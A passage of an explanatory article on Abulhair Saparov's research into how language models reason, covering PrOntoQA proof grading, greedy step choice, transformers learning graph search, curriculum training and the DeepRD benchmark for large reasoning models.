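# Abulhair Saparov's research on language-model reasoning, truthfulness and alignment

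## Who is Abulhair Saparov, and what question runs through the research?

Abulhair Saparov is an assistant professor of computer science at Purdue University. Saparov studies whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reason, and where and why their reasoning fails. Saparov's talk *Can/Will LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2025) defines reasoning as "the process of drawing conclusions from prior knowledge". A right answer alone does not show that a model reasoned, because the question and its answer may have been in the training text, or the model may have exploited an accidental pattern in the wording. In much of this research, Saparov tries to tell these possibilities apart.

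Saparov earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, did postdoctoral research at New York University and joined Purdue in fall 2024, according to Purdue University's *14 New Faculty Members Join Purdue Computer Science* (2024). The main collaborator at Carnegie Mellon was Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher. *Abulhair Saparov*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists papers by the two from 2015 on, including a 2017 paper on a method for turning English sentences into logical formulas. The thesis is dated 2022 in the list *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University*. By October of that year, Saparov was at New York University, working with He He, a language-model researcher who co-wrote most of the studies discussed below.

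### Language models, chains of thought and proofs

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict the next token of a text. A token is roughly a word or part of a word. To produce a passage, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each position in the text and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list, and can use information from other positions to do so. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a prediction. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how much computation can go into any single token.

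Writing out intermediate steps is one way around that limit, because the model's earlier output becomes input for its next prediction. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few worked solutions before a question, and the models then produced a series of intermediate steps, called a chain-of-thought, before the answer. Eight such examples were enough for Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion adjustable numbers, to set a record on a standard collection of math word problems. It beat a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that researchers had trained specially for the task.

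Large reasoning models, which were still new in 2024, learn this habit in training. Developers further train a language model to reason at length before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed). Opinion about these models has shifted sharply. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers at Apple described an "illusion of thinking", with accuracy collapsing on surprisingly simple problems. Reasoning models then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt. It is still unclear how models solve such hard problems, and whether the same models will fail on something that looks easier.

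Saparov's tests use much simpler material than research mathematics. Most rest on one rule of logic, modus ponens. From "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat", it allows the conclusion "Fae is a carnivore". Each application is trivial, and a proof is a chain of them. The difficulty lies in choosing which application to make, as an example from Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, shows. Alice is a mammal, and the task is to prove that Alice can shiver. The rules are these:

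- If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur.
- If Alice has fur, then Alice sheds.
- If Alice is a mammal, then Alice is warm-blooded.
- If Alice is a bird, then Alice is warm-blooded.
- If Alice is warm-blooded, then Alice can shiver.

Two first steps are valid. "Alice has fur" leads to "Alice sheds" and stops there, while "Alice is warm-blooded" leads to the goal. The two statements alone don't show which is better, so a solver has to follow the rules forward from each, or backward from the goal, to find out. If every statement is a point and every rule is an arrow between points, a proof is a path from the known facts to the goal, and finding the proof means searching for that path. A chain-of-thought breaks the path into single steps, but the model still has to search for it. To avoid a wrong turn, it may have to look several arrows ahead before it writes the next sentence.

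### The two questions

Saparov describes the research on a project page at Purdue's center for information security, *Reasoning Capabilities and Limitations of Large-scale Natural Language Understanding Models*. It has two parts. The first examines what current models can do and whether a few basic shortcomings explain their mistakes, and the second examines what future models will be able to do. Saparov wants to find an "upper bound" on their reasoning, meaning tasks on which language models struggle however much data and computing power they get. If such tasks exist, the cause might be the way models are trained, in which case a different training method could remove the limit, or it might be the transformer design itself.

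Work on current models covers several kinds of reasoning besides deduction, including reasoning about cause and effect. Nitish Joshi, Saparov, Yixin Wang and He He suspected that models which state causal facts correctly may only be repeating them from their training text. In a 2024 study, summarized on the ACL Anthology's page *Abulhair Saparov*, they trained models further on made-up data containing only relations of time, relations of space and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise), then tested which causal relations the models inferred. The models tended to infer that X causes Y when the text merely mentioned X first. Even with the order of mention randomized, they still inferred that X caused Y if X happened before Y, which is the *post hoc* fallacy. They did correctly use facts about time and place to deduce when a causal relation was absent.

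Findings like these go out of date as new models appear. In the November 2025 talk, Saparov said that even the largest models of the day struggled with various kinds of reasoning problems, and asked whether larger models, more data or better training would fix this. Testing existing products cannot answer that question, since a failure may disappear with the next release. Saparov instead trains small transformers from scratch on a task for which a program can generate practically unlimited examples. If such a model still fails, a shortage of data cannot be the reason. Applying the results to large models and real tasks requires a second inference, and much of the argument over this research is about whether that inference is sound.

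### The doctoral work: reasoning without a neural network

Before testing language models, Saparov built a very different kind of system, one that is fully symbolic and Bayesian. Saparov and Mitchell (2021) presented it in *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding*, which appeared in a journal in 2022 and shares its title with Saparov's thesis. "Symbolic" means that every sentence meaning, stored fact and inference step is a formula that a person can read. "Bayesian" means that the system weighs competing sets of facts by their probability and revises the weights as it reads new sentences. Older symbolic programs were brittle because they had no principled way to continue when a new sentence contradicted their stored facts. This system responds to a contradiction by shifting probability to another set of facts that fits.

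The Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model is, formally, an account of how sentences could arise. First comes a theory $T$, a collection of axioms that serves as the system's picture of the world. For each sentence $i$ there is a proof $\pi_i$ from those axioms, whose conclusion is a logical form $x_i$, and then an English sentence $y_i$ that expresses $x_i$. The probability of the whole is

$$p(T)\prod_i p(\pi_i \mid T)\,p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

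To understand a text, the program has to work backward, recovering the logical forms, the proofs and the theory from the sentences alone.

Take the sentence "Alex wrote a book". The parser turns it into

$$\exists a\,(\mathrm{name}(a)=\text{“Alex”} \wedge \exists b\,(\mathrm{book}(b) \wedge \exists w\,(\mathrm{write}(w) \wedge \mathrm{arg1}(w)=a \wedge \mathrm{arg2}(w)=b))).$$

The formula means that there is something named Alex, a book, and an act of writing in which Alex writes the book. The reasoning part of the program, not the parser, determines which Alex this is by looking for a proof of the formula. Proving that something exists requires an actual object, so the program tries the objects already in its theory as well as a new one, and it favors objects whose known facts match the formula. If the theory is still empty, all three objects must be new, and the program adds five axioms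 from which the formula follows: $c_1$ is a book, $c_2$ is an act of writing, $c_3$ has the name "Alex", $c_3$ is the writer in $c_2$, and $c_1$ is the thing written.

This is abduction, working back from an observation to facts that would explain it. Deduction starts from fixed axioms and may search for a very long time without finding a proof. Abduction can create the axiom it lacks, which makes a first proof easy to find, but far too many theories would explain the same sentence. The program therefore ranks theories by probability. Its model generates axioms one by one, and the $i$-th is new with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+i-1)$ and otherwise repeats an earlier one. Saparov and Mitchell set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so by the tenth draw the chance of a new axiom is about 1.1 percent. This makes compact theories more probable than sprawling ones. The program improves its first guess by proposing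 random changes, such as replacing the bare fact that an object is a square with the rule that every rectangle which is also a rhombus is a square. It accepts or rejects each change according to how the probabilities compare (the Metropolis–Hastings method).

To judge whether a statement is true, the program computes the probability of the statement together with everything it has already processed, then does the same for the statement's negation. If the two probabilities differ enough, the program returns "true" or "false". Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

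### Two tests of the system

Saparov and Mitchell tested the system on two sets of questions without training it on either. They had written many of its grammar rules by hand and taught it the necessary vocabulary from only 55 labeled sentences, mostly about astronomy, and short lists of nouns, adjectives and verbs.

ProofWriter is a set of short, computer-generated texts with statements to mark as true, false or unknown. On 5,270 examples about birds and electric circuits, Saparov and Mitchell's system scored 100 percent with intuitionistic logic and 93.43 percent with classical logic. Two versions of a transformer that other researchers had trained on different parts of ProofWriter scored 91.99 and 98.82 percent. One example shows why the two logics scored differently. The text states that the switch is on, that the circuit is complete if it has the switch and the switch is on, and that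 the circuit is also complete if it does not have the switch. Under classical logic the circuit must be complete, because it either has the switch or lacks it. Intuitionistic logic does not assume that one of the two must hold, and the dataset, whose creators used intuitionistic rules, gives the answer as "unknown". The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the transformers had to learn to reason from examples, whereas Saparov and Mitchell built the rules of deduction into their system. They themselves call the comparison imperfect.

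Saparov and Mitchell made the other set, FictionalGeoQA, themselves. It has 600 geography questions, each with a paragraph that contains the necessary facts and some irrelevant ones. About two thirds of the sentences come from Simple English Wikipedia, with every place name replaced by an invented one. A typical paragraph gives the lengths of three rivers in Wulstershire and a rule that no river shorter than 400 kilometers is major. The question is which rivers there are not major. Knowledge of real rivers doesn't help to find the answer, the River Elsuir, which is 207 kilometers long.

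| System | Correct answers on FictionalGeoQA (%) |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic Worldbuilding | 43.1 |
| UnifiedQA (neural language model) | 33.8 |
| Boxer parser with a theorem prover (E or Vampire) | 9.7 |
| Saparov and Mitchell's parser with Vampire | 9.0 |
| Saparov and Mitchell's parser with E | 5.0 |

The symbolic system's lead over UnifiedQA was largest where a paragraph defined a new concept, such as "major" rivers. It scored 33.3 percent there, against 7.3 for UnifiedQA. On the 30 questions that required counting, UnifiedQA got 20 percent right and the symbolic system got none. UnifiedQA dates from 2020, so the overall lead is weak evidence about today's language models. The symbolic system's parser covered only 79.8 percent of the material, because it could not handle English constructions that Saparov and Mitchell had not yet written into the grammar.

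The bottom two rows of the table are more relevant to Saparov's later work. For these, Saparov and Mitchell kept their parser but replaced their abductive reasoning method with a conventional theorem prover, which works by deduction. On almost every question, the number of possible steps exploded before the prover reached an answer. Abduction avoided this explosion, but the program proposed random changes without considering the question, so it could waste effort on proofs unrelated to geography when answering a geography question. Saparov and Mitchell identified two obstacles to larger theories: this lack of direction and the work of keeping the whole theory consistent. The system therefore already had trouble choosing steps that served its goal, even though every step was valid by construction.

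### What carried over

By the autumn of 2022, Saparov was studying language models rather than scaling up the symbolic system, but kept two habits from the doctoral work. One was using invented worlds. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) worried that a model asked about real things may retrieve the answer instead of deriving it. Their test, PrOntoQA, therefore includes questions about made-up categories, for which the model has no stored answers to retrieve.

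The other was the insistence on steps that someone can check. In the Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model this took no extra work, since the steps were formulas from the start. A language model produces English, and grading only its final "true" or "false" would again leave doubt about how it got there. Saparov and He generated their questions from a grammar simple enough to run in reverse, so a parser can turn each sentence of the model's chain-of-thought back into a formula. A program then checks whether that formula follows from the ones before it and whether it brings the proof closer to its goal.

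## Can language models plan a proof, or only take valid steps?

A model can write a proof in which every sentence follows from earlier ones and still never reach the goal. The best model that Saparov and He tested on PrOntoQA (Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering) in 2022 almost always took valid steps, but it often took steps that didn't lead toward the goal.

### How PrOntoQA builds a question

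The program behind PrOntoQA first generates an ontology, here a chain of three to ten concepts, each a kind of the next, such as cat, carnivore, mammal and vertebrate. Concepts can also have properties (carnivores are not herbivorous). To make a proof, the program picks a starting concept at random, declares that some individual belongs to it ("Fae is a cat") and moves up the chain by applying modus ponens until the proof has the required number of steps. It then uses a simple grammar to turn the chain into a paragraph of short sentences and the end of the proof into a true-or-false question.

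In one example from Saparov and He, the premises are that cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and carnivores are not herbivorous, along with a few more facts about mammals and vertebrates. Fae is a cat, and the question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. The proof takes two steps, first that Fae is a carnivore and then that Fae is not herbivorous. But after the first step, "Fae is a mammal" is an equally valid next sentence, because carnivores are mammals, and it leads away from the answer.

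Questions built this way have a loophole. Suppose the question is whether Sally, a cat, is a vertebrate. Only one sentence in the paragraph mentions vertebrates, and whether it contains "not" reveals the answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT answered questions with this loophole almost perfectly. The program therefore inserts a distractor at a random place in the paragraph. This is a sentence that gives an unrelated concept the opposite property, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate".

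### Grading each written step

The grading program parses a model's sentences back into logic, then classifies each step by validity, atomicity and utility. A step is strictly valid if it follows from earlier statements by modus ponens alone, broadly valid if it needs some other sound rule, and invalid otherwise. It is atomic if it applies a rule exactly once, and non-atomic if it skips part of the reasoning. For utility, a step is misleading if its premises are in the correct proof but its conclusion is not. A step that is strictly valid, atomic and not misleading is called "canonical".

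| The model has written | It then writes | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a carnivore | Fae is not herbivorous | Canonical |
| Fae is a carnivore | Fae is a mammal | Strictly valid and atomic, but misleading |
| Fae is a cat | Fae is not herbivorous | Strictly valid, but non-atomic |
| Fae is a cat | Every cat is a mammal | Broadly valid, but misleading |
| Fae is a carnivore | Every carnivore is a cat | Invalid |

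A proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps connects the given facts to the conclusion, even if the model also wrote bad steps. Saparov and He tried several definitions of "acceptable" and compared how often proofs counted as correct with how often the models gave the right final answer. The two rates agreed best under the most permissive definition, which allows skipped steps and other sound rules, and poorly under the strictest, which allows only canonical steps. They concluded that final answers are a fair measure of reasoning, at least on questions without the loophole.

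### Valid steps, wrong turns

Saparov and He tested six OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. The most capable was text-davinci-002, the version of InstructGPT mentioned above, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Each prompt contained eight solved examples followed by a new question, whose proof took one, three or five steps. Some questions contained true statements about real concepts, some contained mostly false statements about real concepts ("All mammals are cats"), and some used invented concepts such as "wumpus". The sentences either followed the order of the proof ("bottom-up") or reversed it ("top-down"). They ran 48 experiments with 400 questions each.

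Only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. It handled one-step and three-step proofs well, but its accuracy fell to chance on five-step proofs with the facts in top-down order. Proofs that used true statements about real concepts were easier. Accuracy on these did not drop between three and five steps, apparently because the model could skip some steps by using what it had learned in training, which would not help in an unfamiliar domain.

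The individual steps were much better than the whole proofs. With invented concepts and five-step proofs, 93.2 percent of steps were strictly valid and 5.9 percent were invalid. The paper also gives 93.2 percent as the share of canonical steps, but both figures can't be exact, because some strictly valid steps were misleading and so not canonical. To find out what went wrong, Saparov and He looked for the first non-canonical step in each failed proof. For text-davinci-002, this was most often a valid, atomic but misleading step, and far less often an invalid one. Smaller models were more likely to go wrong first with an invalid or skipped step.

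For example, in one failed proof, the model was told that Alex is a zumpus and asked whether Alex is hot. It correctly worked up four concepts to "Alex is a dumpus". The text included the rule that no dumpus is hot, so one more step would have finished the proof. Instead the model wrote that Alex is a vumpus, which was true but didn't help answer the question, and then that Alex is a numpus, where the chain ends. With no rule left to apply, it made one up ("Numpuses are jompuses"), reasoned from it back to the starting concept, and finished with "Alex is feisty. True".

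Saparov and He call language models greedy reasoners, borrowing the computer science term for a method that takes whatever looks best at the moment without checking where it leads. At a fork, text-davinci-002 picked one valid step without systematically exploring the others, and sometimes picked wrongly. It sometimes returned to the correct path, but the longer it stayed off, the less likely it was to return. The forks for Fae and Alex are about as easy as possible, because the goal is a single step away and is stated in the question. Saparov's later search experiments require solvers to look much further ahead.

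Saparov and He tested whether two other prompting methods would fix this, using 100 of the hardest questions (five steps, invented concepts, top-down order), on which the ordinary prompt gave 54.5 percent correct proofs. The first method, self-consistency, sampled 40 chains-of-thought for each question and selected the proof with the most support among them. It scored 56 percent. On the questions it got wrong, the model gave a higher probability to the wrong proof than to the right one, so searching harder for the most probable text would not help. The second method used solved examples that contained wrong turns followed by recoveries, as in depth-first search, which follows one path to its end and then backs up to try another. It scored 55 percent. With only 100 questions, the experiment could have missed a gain of several points, but it rules out a large one.

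### More rules: PrOntoQA-OOD

PrOntoQA covers one rule, proofs of at most five steps and very simple sentences. In 2023 Saparov, He and five colleagues extended it as PrOntoQA-OOD, for "Out-Of-Demonstration". The new version has six rules and can combine them in compound proofs, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025). The rules are modus ponens, joining two facts with "and", taking one fact out of such a pair, adding an alternative with "or", proof by cases and proof by contradiction. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Saparov's group, reports that the original experiments found lower accuracy when the correct proof was longer. Hsiao and Dutta gave 23 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) 100 questions on each rule.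 All of them scored above 95 percent on the two "and" rules. On proof by contradiction, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters got none right, and a Stable LM 2 model with 1.6 billion got 22 percent. Hsiao and Dutta infer a threshold for reasoning at about 1.6 billion parameters, but the evidence for it is weak because the models also differ in their training data.

### How later models do

The 2022 results come from models that are now very old. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, compared leading models from December 2023 and August 2024 on PrOntoQA and concluded that progress had stalled. They then added models from June 2025 in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), and progress had resumed. Their questions took one to three steps and used false statements about real concepts, with distractors. They asked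 each model up to 300 questions with each of several prompts, some of which taught a proof strategy.

| Model | Year tested | Correct with a plain prompt (%) | Average tokens written with that prompt | Correct with the best prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 47.0 | 20 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 83.0 | 2 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 93.3 | 300 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 94.3 | 1,812 | 97.0 |
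| o3 | 2025 | 96.7 | 891 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 98.7 | 214 | 100 |

The three 2025 models, all large reasoning models, wrote out every step of the proof in at least 99 percent of their correct answers. So they do find the proof, at least on short problems. It is less clear whether they choose the right branch the first time, because the grading ignored extra steps. A model that writes a thousand tokens about a three-step proof has plenty of room to try a wrong branch and then go back.

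On harder proofs, the main weakness may now be execution rather than planning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write, check and repair proofs in a simplified logical notation. Their checker ignores small notation errors and finds the first real error, which separates bad plans from bad execution. The leading models often had surprisingly good proof strategies but carried them out unreliably. Saparov and He found nearly the reverse in 2022, when models took good steps but planned badly. Planning is still not solved, though, and as of May 2026, tasks that required keeping track of many interacting constraints were far from solved.

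Small models still struggle even with modus ponens when proofs are long. Huang and colleagues extended PrOntoQA to longer proofs and tested Qwen3-1.7B on them. It scored 57.1 percent after special training in choosing proof steps, and 52.0 percent after an equal amount of ordinary training on the same kind of problem.

### Do the written steps show how the model got its answer?

PrOntoQA grades what a model writes. A chain-of-thought is faithful if the written steps are what actually led to the answer, and a perfectly valid proof can fail this test. The model might have settled on "true" before it wrote a word. (McGinness and Baumgartner also report "faithfulness" scores, but these measure whether a model followed the strategy in its prompt.)

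There is good evidence that models don't always need the written steps. In the table above, GPT-4 answered 83 percent of questions correctly while writing only "True" or "False", about two tokens. When the prompt told it to reason step by step, it wrote 123 tokens on average and its score fell to 75 percent. If the model can usually get the answer without writing a proof, then a proof it writes for a similar question may not be how it reached the answer.

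Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about planning. They trained models to name the next step of a proof immediately, without written reasoning, and the models learned to do this even when the right choice depended on rules many steps away. All the exploring of alternatives happens inside the network's layers, so a parser can't detect it from the text, which shows only the branch the model chose. Because the models were specially trained on artificial problems, the result shows what transformers can do rather than what commercial models usually do.

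The steps a model writes don't reliably show which inferences it accepts as valid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often make faulty inferences in their proofs but reject the same inferences when shown them on their own.

None of this proves that a particular chain-of-thought is unfaithful. A better test would be to change a written step and see whether the answer changes too. The greedy-reasoner finding depends little on whether the chain-of-thought is faithful, because it concerns the proofs that models write, and those proofs did go wrong where several valid steps were available. It is weaker evidence about why the model chose the wrong one.

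### Valid explanations, but not the simplest

The work described so far concerns deduction. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) examines abduction and induction. The worldbuilding model from Saparov's doctoral work also used abduction. Induction goes from cases to a general rule; for example, several cats are cute, so perhaps all cats are. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

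Their test, InAbHyD, also uses invented concepts, now arranged in a branching tree. The program hides some of the facts and rules, and lists observations that follow from them. The model has to propose hypotheses that explain the observations. An answer is weakly correct if it explains all of them, and strongly correct if it matches the hidden statements exactly. Sun and Saparov also score the quality of a set of hypotheses $H$ against the hidden set $H^*$:

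$$q(H)=\frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H} n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h\in H^*} n(h)}$$

Here $n(h)$ is the number of times hypothesis $h$ appears in the proofs of the observations. If $H$ fails to explain every observation, its quality is zero. In the paper's example, the hidden statements are that Fae is a tiger, that mammals are hairy and that rodents are mammals. Each appears in three proofs, so the average is 3. Suppose a model proposes the first two but replaces the rule about rodents with separate rules for rats and squirrels, and adds that cats are hairy. Those five hypotheses explain every observation, but they appear only ten times in total, an average of 2, so the quality is 2/3.

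Sun and Saparov checked the formula by asking three people with graduate degrees to choose the best of three explanations for each of 100 questions. The formula's choice matched the majority's 79 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a simple rule based on length.

They tested seven models, including o3 and, in a 2026 revision, GPT-5.4. With one hidden statement and a tree of height one, every model scored above 80 percent on both kinds of accuracy. With several hidden statements, the scores of all but GPT-4o fell steeply, from above 80 percent to below 50, when the height went from one to two, even though the average number of hidden statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At height four, where the average question has 6.6 hidden statements and 20 observations, every model still explained all the observations at least 20 percent of the time, but strong accuracy and quality were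 extremely low. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the older Llama3-70B throughout. Their weak accuracy was often close to perfect on shallow trees, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew.

As in PrOntoQA, the models produce something logically acceptable more easily than they produce the right answer. Common mistakes include reversing a rule (all mammals are cats), adding hypotheses that a more general one already covers, and repeating an observation as its own explanation. On the taller trees, eight solved examples helped if they were equally complex, but easy ones made little difference. When Sun and Saparov trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on such questions, its strong accuracy rose by 11 points at height one but only 1.5 points at height four.

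## Does scale or better training teach a model to search?

A model has to look ahead to avoid a valid but misleading step, and the models that Saparov and He tested in 2022 often failed to do so. To find out why, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers only on search, using hundreds of millions of generated examples.

Each example is a directed graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by one-way arrows (edges). The model receives the edges in random order, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and must name the next vertex on a path to the goal. This is equivalent to choosing the next step in a proof. When the researchers replaced the edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", training went much the same way.

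They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a solver must explore before it can tell which first move is right. Let $P$ be the path to the goal, and let $S_1, S_2, \dots$ be the other paths from the start, which do not otherwise meet $P$. Then the lookahead is

$$L=\min\{|P|,\ \max_i|S_i|\},$$

where the bars give the length of a path. The formula takes the minimum because a solver can stop as soon as it reaches the goal or runs out of alternatives. In the earlier example about Alice, the path to "Alice can shiver" and the dead end at "Alice sheds" are both two steps long, so the lookahead is 2. A long path with no forks is easy by this measure, since there is only one possible first move.

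If edges are placed at random, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer, so a model can do well on such graphs by checking only the nearest vertices. The researchers built a "balanced" training set, in which every lookahead is equally common and simple shortcuts don't reveal the answer. A six-layer model trained on random graphs did badly even at a lookahead of 5, although its training data included some examples that hard. A model of the same design trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on every type of test graph, up to the maximum lookahead of 20. A third model, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, also handled 13 and 14 but nothing larger.

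### How the trained models search

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues then changed the connections between positions in the successful models, one at a time, to see which ones affected the answer. They traced those connections back to the input. In almost all the examples, the trace matched a method they call path-merging, in which the network stores, for each vertex, a set of vertices that can be reached from it. At each layer, the network can merge that set with the set stored for a vertex at the first set's outer edge.

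Suppose the graph is a chain that runs from vertex 1 to vertex 9.

| Stage | Farthest vertex in the set for vertex 1 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Edges read | 2 | The edge from 1 to 2 |
| First merge | 3 | The set for vertex 2 |
| Second merge | 5 | The set for vertex 3 |
| Third merge | 9 | The set for vertex 5 |

All the sets grow at the same time, so by the third merge the set for vertex 5 includes vertex 9. The distance covered can double at each layer, so three merges are enough for eight steps. The models often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than the training graphs required, so training did not require efficient merging. This helps explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed at lookaheads slightly above 12.

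### Larger graphs and larger models

The method became much harder to learn as the graphs grew. For each graph size, the researchers trained 14 eight-layer models from different random starting values, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. They then kept the graphs at 31 vertices and varied the model size. Larger models reached a mediocre partial solution sooner, but size had no clear effect on how much more training they needed to reach the full solution.

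Letting the model write out its search helped, but didn't solve the problem. In one version, the model had to continue a depth-first search one vertex at a time. A three-layer model learned this at every graph size tested, but with more difficulty as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation, because each example took much more. A second version split each step into choosing a visited vertex and then naming one of its unvisited neighbors. This also got harder on larger graphs, and again larger models did not help.

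Saparov, Pawar and colleagues concluded that scaling up with standard training would not produce robust search. They added that much larger models might still learn to do it, and that a curriculum (training that moves from easy problems to hard ones) or a different architecture might help.

Whether size helps also depends on the graph. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, studied a related task in which the prompt doesn't include the graph. The model learns from thousands of pairs of vertices, each labeled with whether a path connects them, and must then judge new pairs from the same graph. On a grid where all edges point up or to the right, a path exists exactly when neither coordinate decreases, so the model only has to learn each vertex's coordinates. Larger models did this better. On a graph of ten separate chains with 100 vertices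 in total, no such simple comparison works, and larger models did no better. Accuracy did rise when the chains were longer, from about 60 percent with 50 vertices to nearly 100 percent with 200 or more, probably because longer chains supply more connected pairs to learn from.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why the training data matters so much. They studied graphs with two-way edges and a simplified transformer whose reach can triple at each layer. They proved that a model with $L$ layers (here $L$ counts layers, not lookahead) can handle every graph in which connected vertices are at most $3^L$ steps apart, and that no such model with nonnegative weights can handle every graph beyond that distance. Training can push the model toward following paths or toward guessing that two vertices are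 connected if both have many edges. Graphs within the model's capacity favor following paths. If too many training graphs exceed that capacity, training favors guessing, because following paths can't produce the right answers for those graphs.

An ordinary two-layer transformer behaved as the theory predicts. After training on random 20-vertex graphs, it was almost perfect on similar graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains. When Ye and colleagues removed training graphs with distances above the limit of nine ($3^2$), the model handled the chains too. Lowering the cutoff below nine made results worse, because models that never saw distances at the limit failed on them. So adding harder examples can make a model worse if it doesn't yet have the means to solve them.

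### Starting with easy problems

Huang and colleagues found that a curriculum helped when they trained models to name the next proof step without written reasoning. They began with short lookaheads and raised the maximum each time the model reached 98 percent accuracy, while enlarging the pool of made-up words. Trained this way, Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model, reached 98 percent accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256. The same model stalled at about 45 percent when it was trained on the full range from the start.

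Model size also mattered. Huang and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's progress to estimate the largest lookahead it could ever learn. In the Pythia family, whose models differ mainly in size, the estimates were 51 for the model with 410 million parameters, 82 for 1.4 billion and 235 for 2.8 billion. The estimate for Qwen3-0.6B was 324, although it is smaller than two of these models. That estimate fell to about 120 when training started from random parameters instead of pretrained ones.

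This revises the 2024 result on scale, although the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The 2024 models were tiny and had no pretraining, while the hardest problems in the curriculum had only two branches. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of branches to four, the lookahead reached with the same computation fell from 128 to 64. The ceilings are also extrapolations, but the slowdown is real, since Pythia-1.4B spent about 42 percent of its computation on the last five steps, from 71 to 75. The number of layers probably doesn't limit these models, because path-merging would need only nine merges to cover 324 steps.

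The evidence on other architectures is more limited. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. For up to eight steps, the model could determine whether a path of $N$ steps existed if it had at least $N$ rounds of computation, but with one round fewer it did no better than chance. However, the researchers let each vertex exchange information only with its neighbors, so the model did not have to work out the graph's structure from a shuffled list.

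### Where large reasoning models break down

Large reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they don't need to find the whole path inside the network. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tested them on the hard part of NLGraph, an older graph benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a correct path 99 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 96 percent. But these graphs are hard only in that they have many vertices. They have so many edges that the average lookahead is below 2.

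Saparov and his colleagues therefore built the Deep Reasoning Dataset, or DeepRD. It has 2,220 problems, with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 possible first moves, plus long chains with no forks. Each graph appears both as a list of edges, for which the model must give a full path, and as a set of English rules, for which it must name only the next proof step.

On the lists of edges, accuracy fell abruptly at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, or at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches, and eventually reached zero. The English version was harder, and R1 and the full o3 model began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. With two possible moves, their accuracy settled near one half, the same as guessing.

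This resembles the collapse that *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers, had reported. Lawsen objected that the models in that study ran out of tokens because some of the puzzles need exponentially many moves. That objection doesn't apply well to DeepRD, because the number of steps needed grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, and R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits. They also tended to write less as the lookahead grew. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, the ordinary language models tested on DeepRD, did reach their limits, so their scores are harder to interpret.

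To see what went wrong, Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning on 40 failed problems with lookaheads of at least 300.

| Error in R1's reasoning | Said there was no path (20 cases) | Gave a wrong path (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a necessary edge partway | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked one of the branches at the start | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

Some cases contain more than one error. After overlooking an edge, R1 usually continued sensibly along the wrong branch. The 2022 models failed differently, by picking a bad step from several valid ones. The models that Rameshkumar and colleagues tested also failed on long chains, where there is only one possible next step, but were nearly perfect when the edges of a chain appeared in the right order. The researchers conclude that the models lack reasoning ability. The results also fit a narrower explanation, that much of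 the difficulty may lie in finding the next edge in a long, shuffled list without missing any.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

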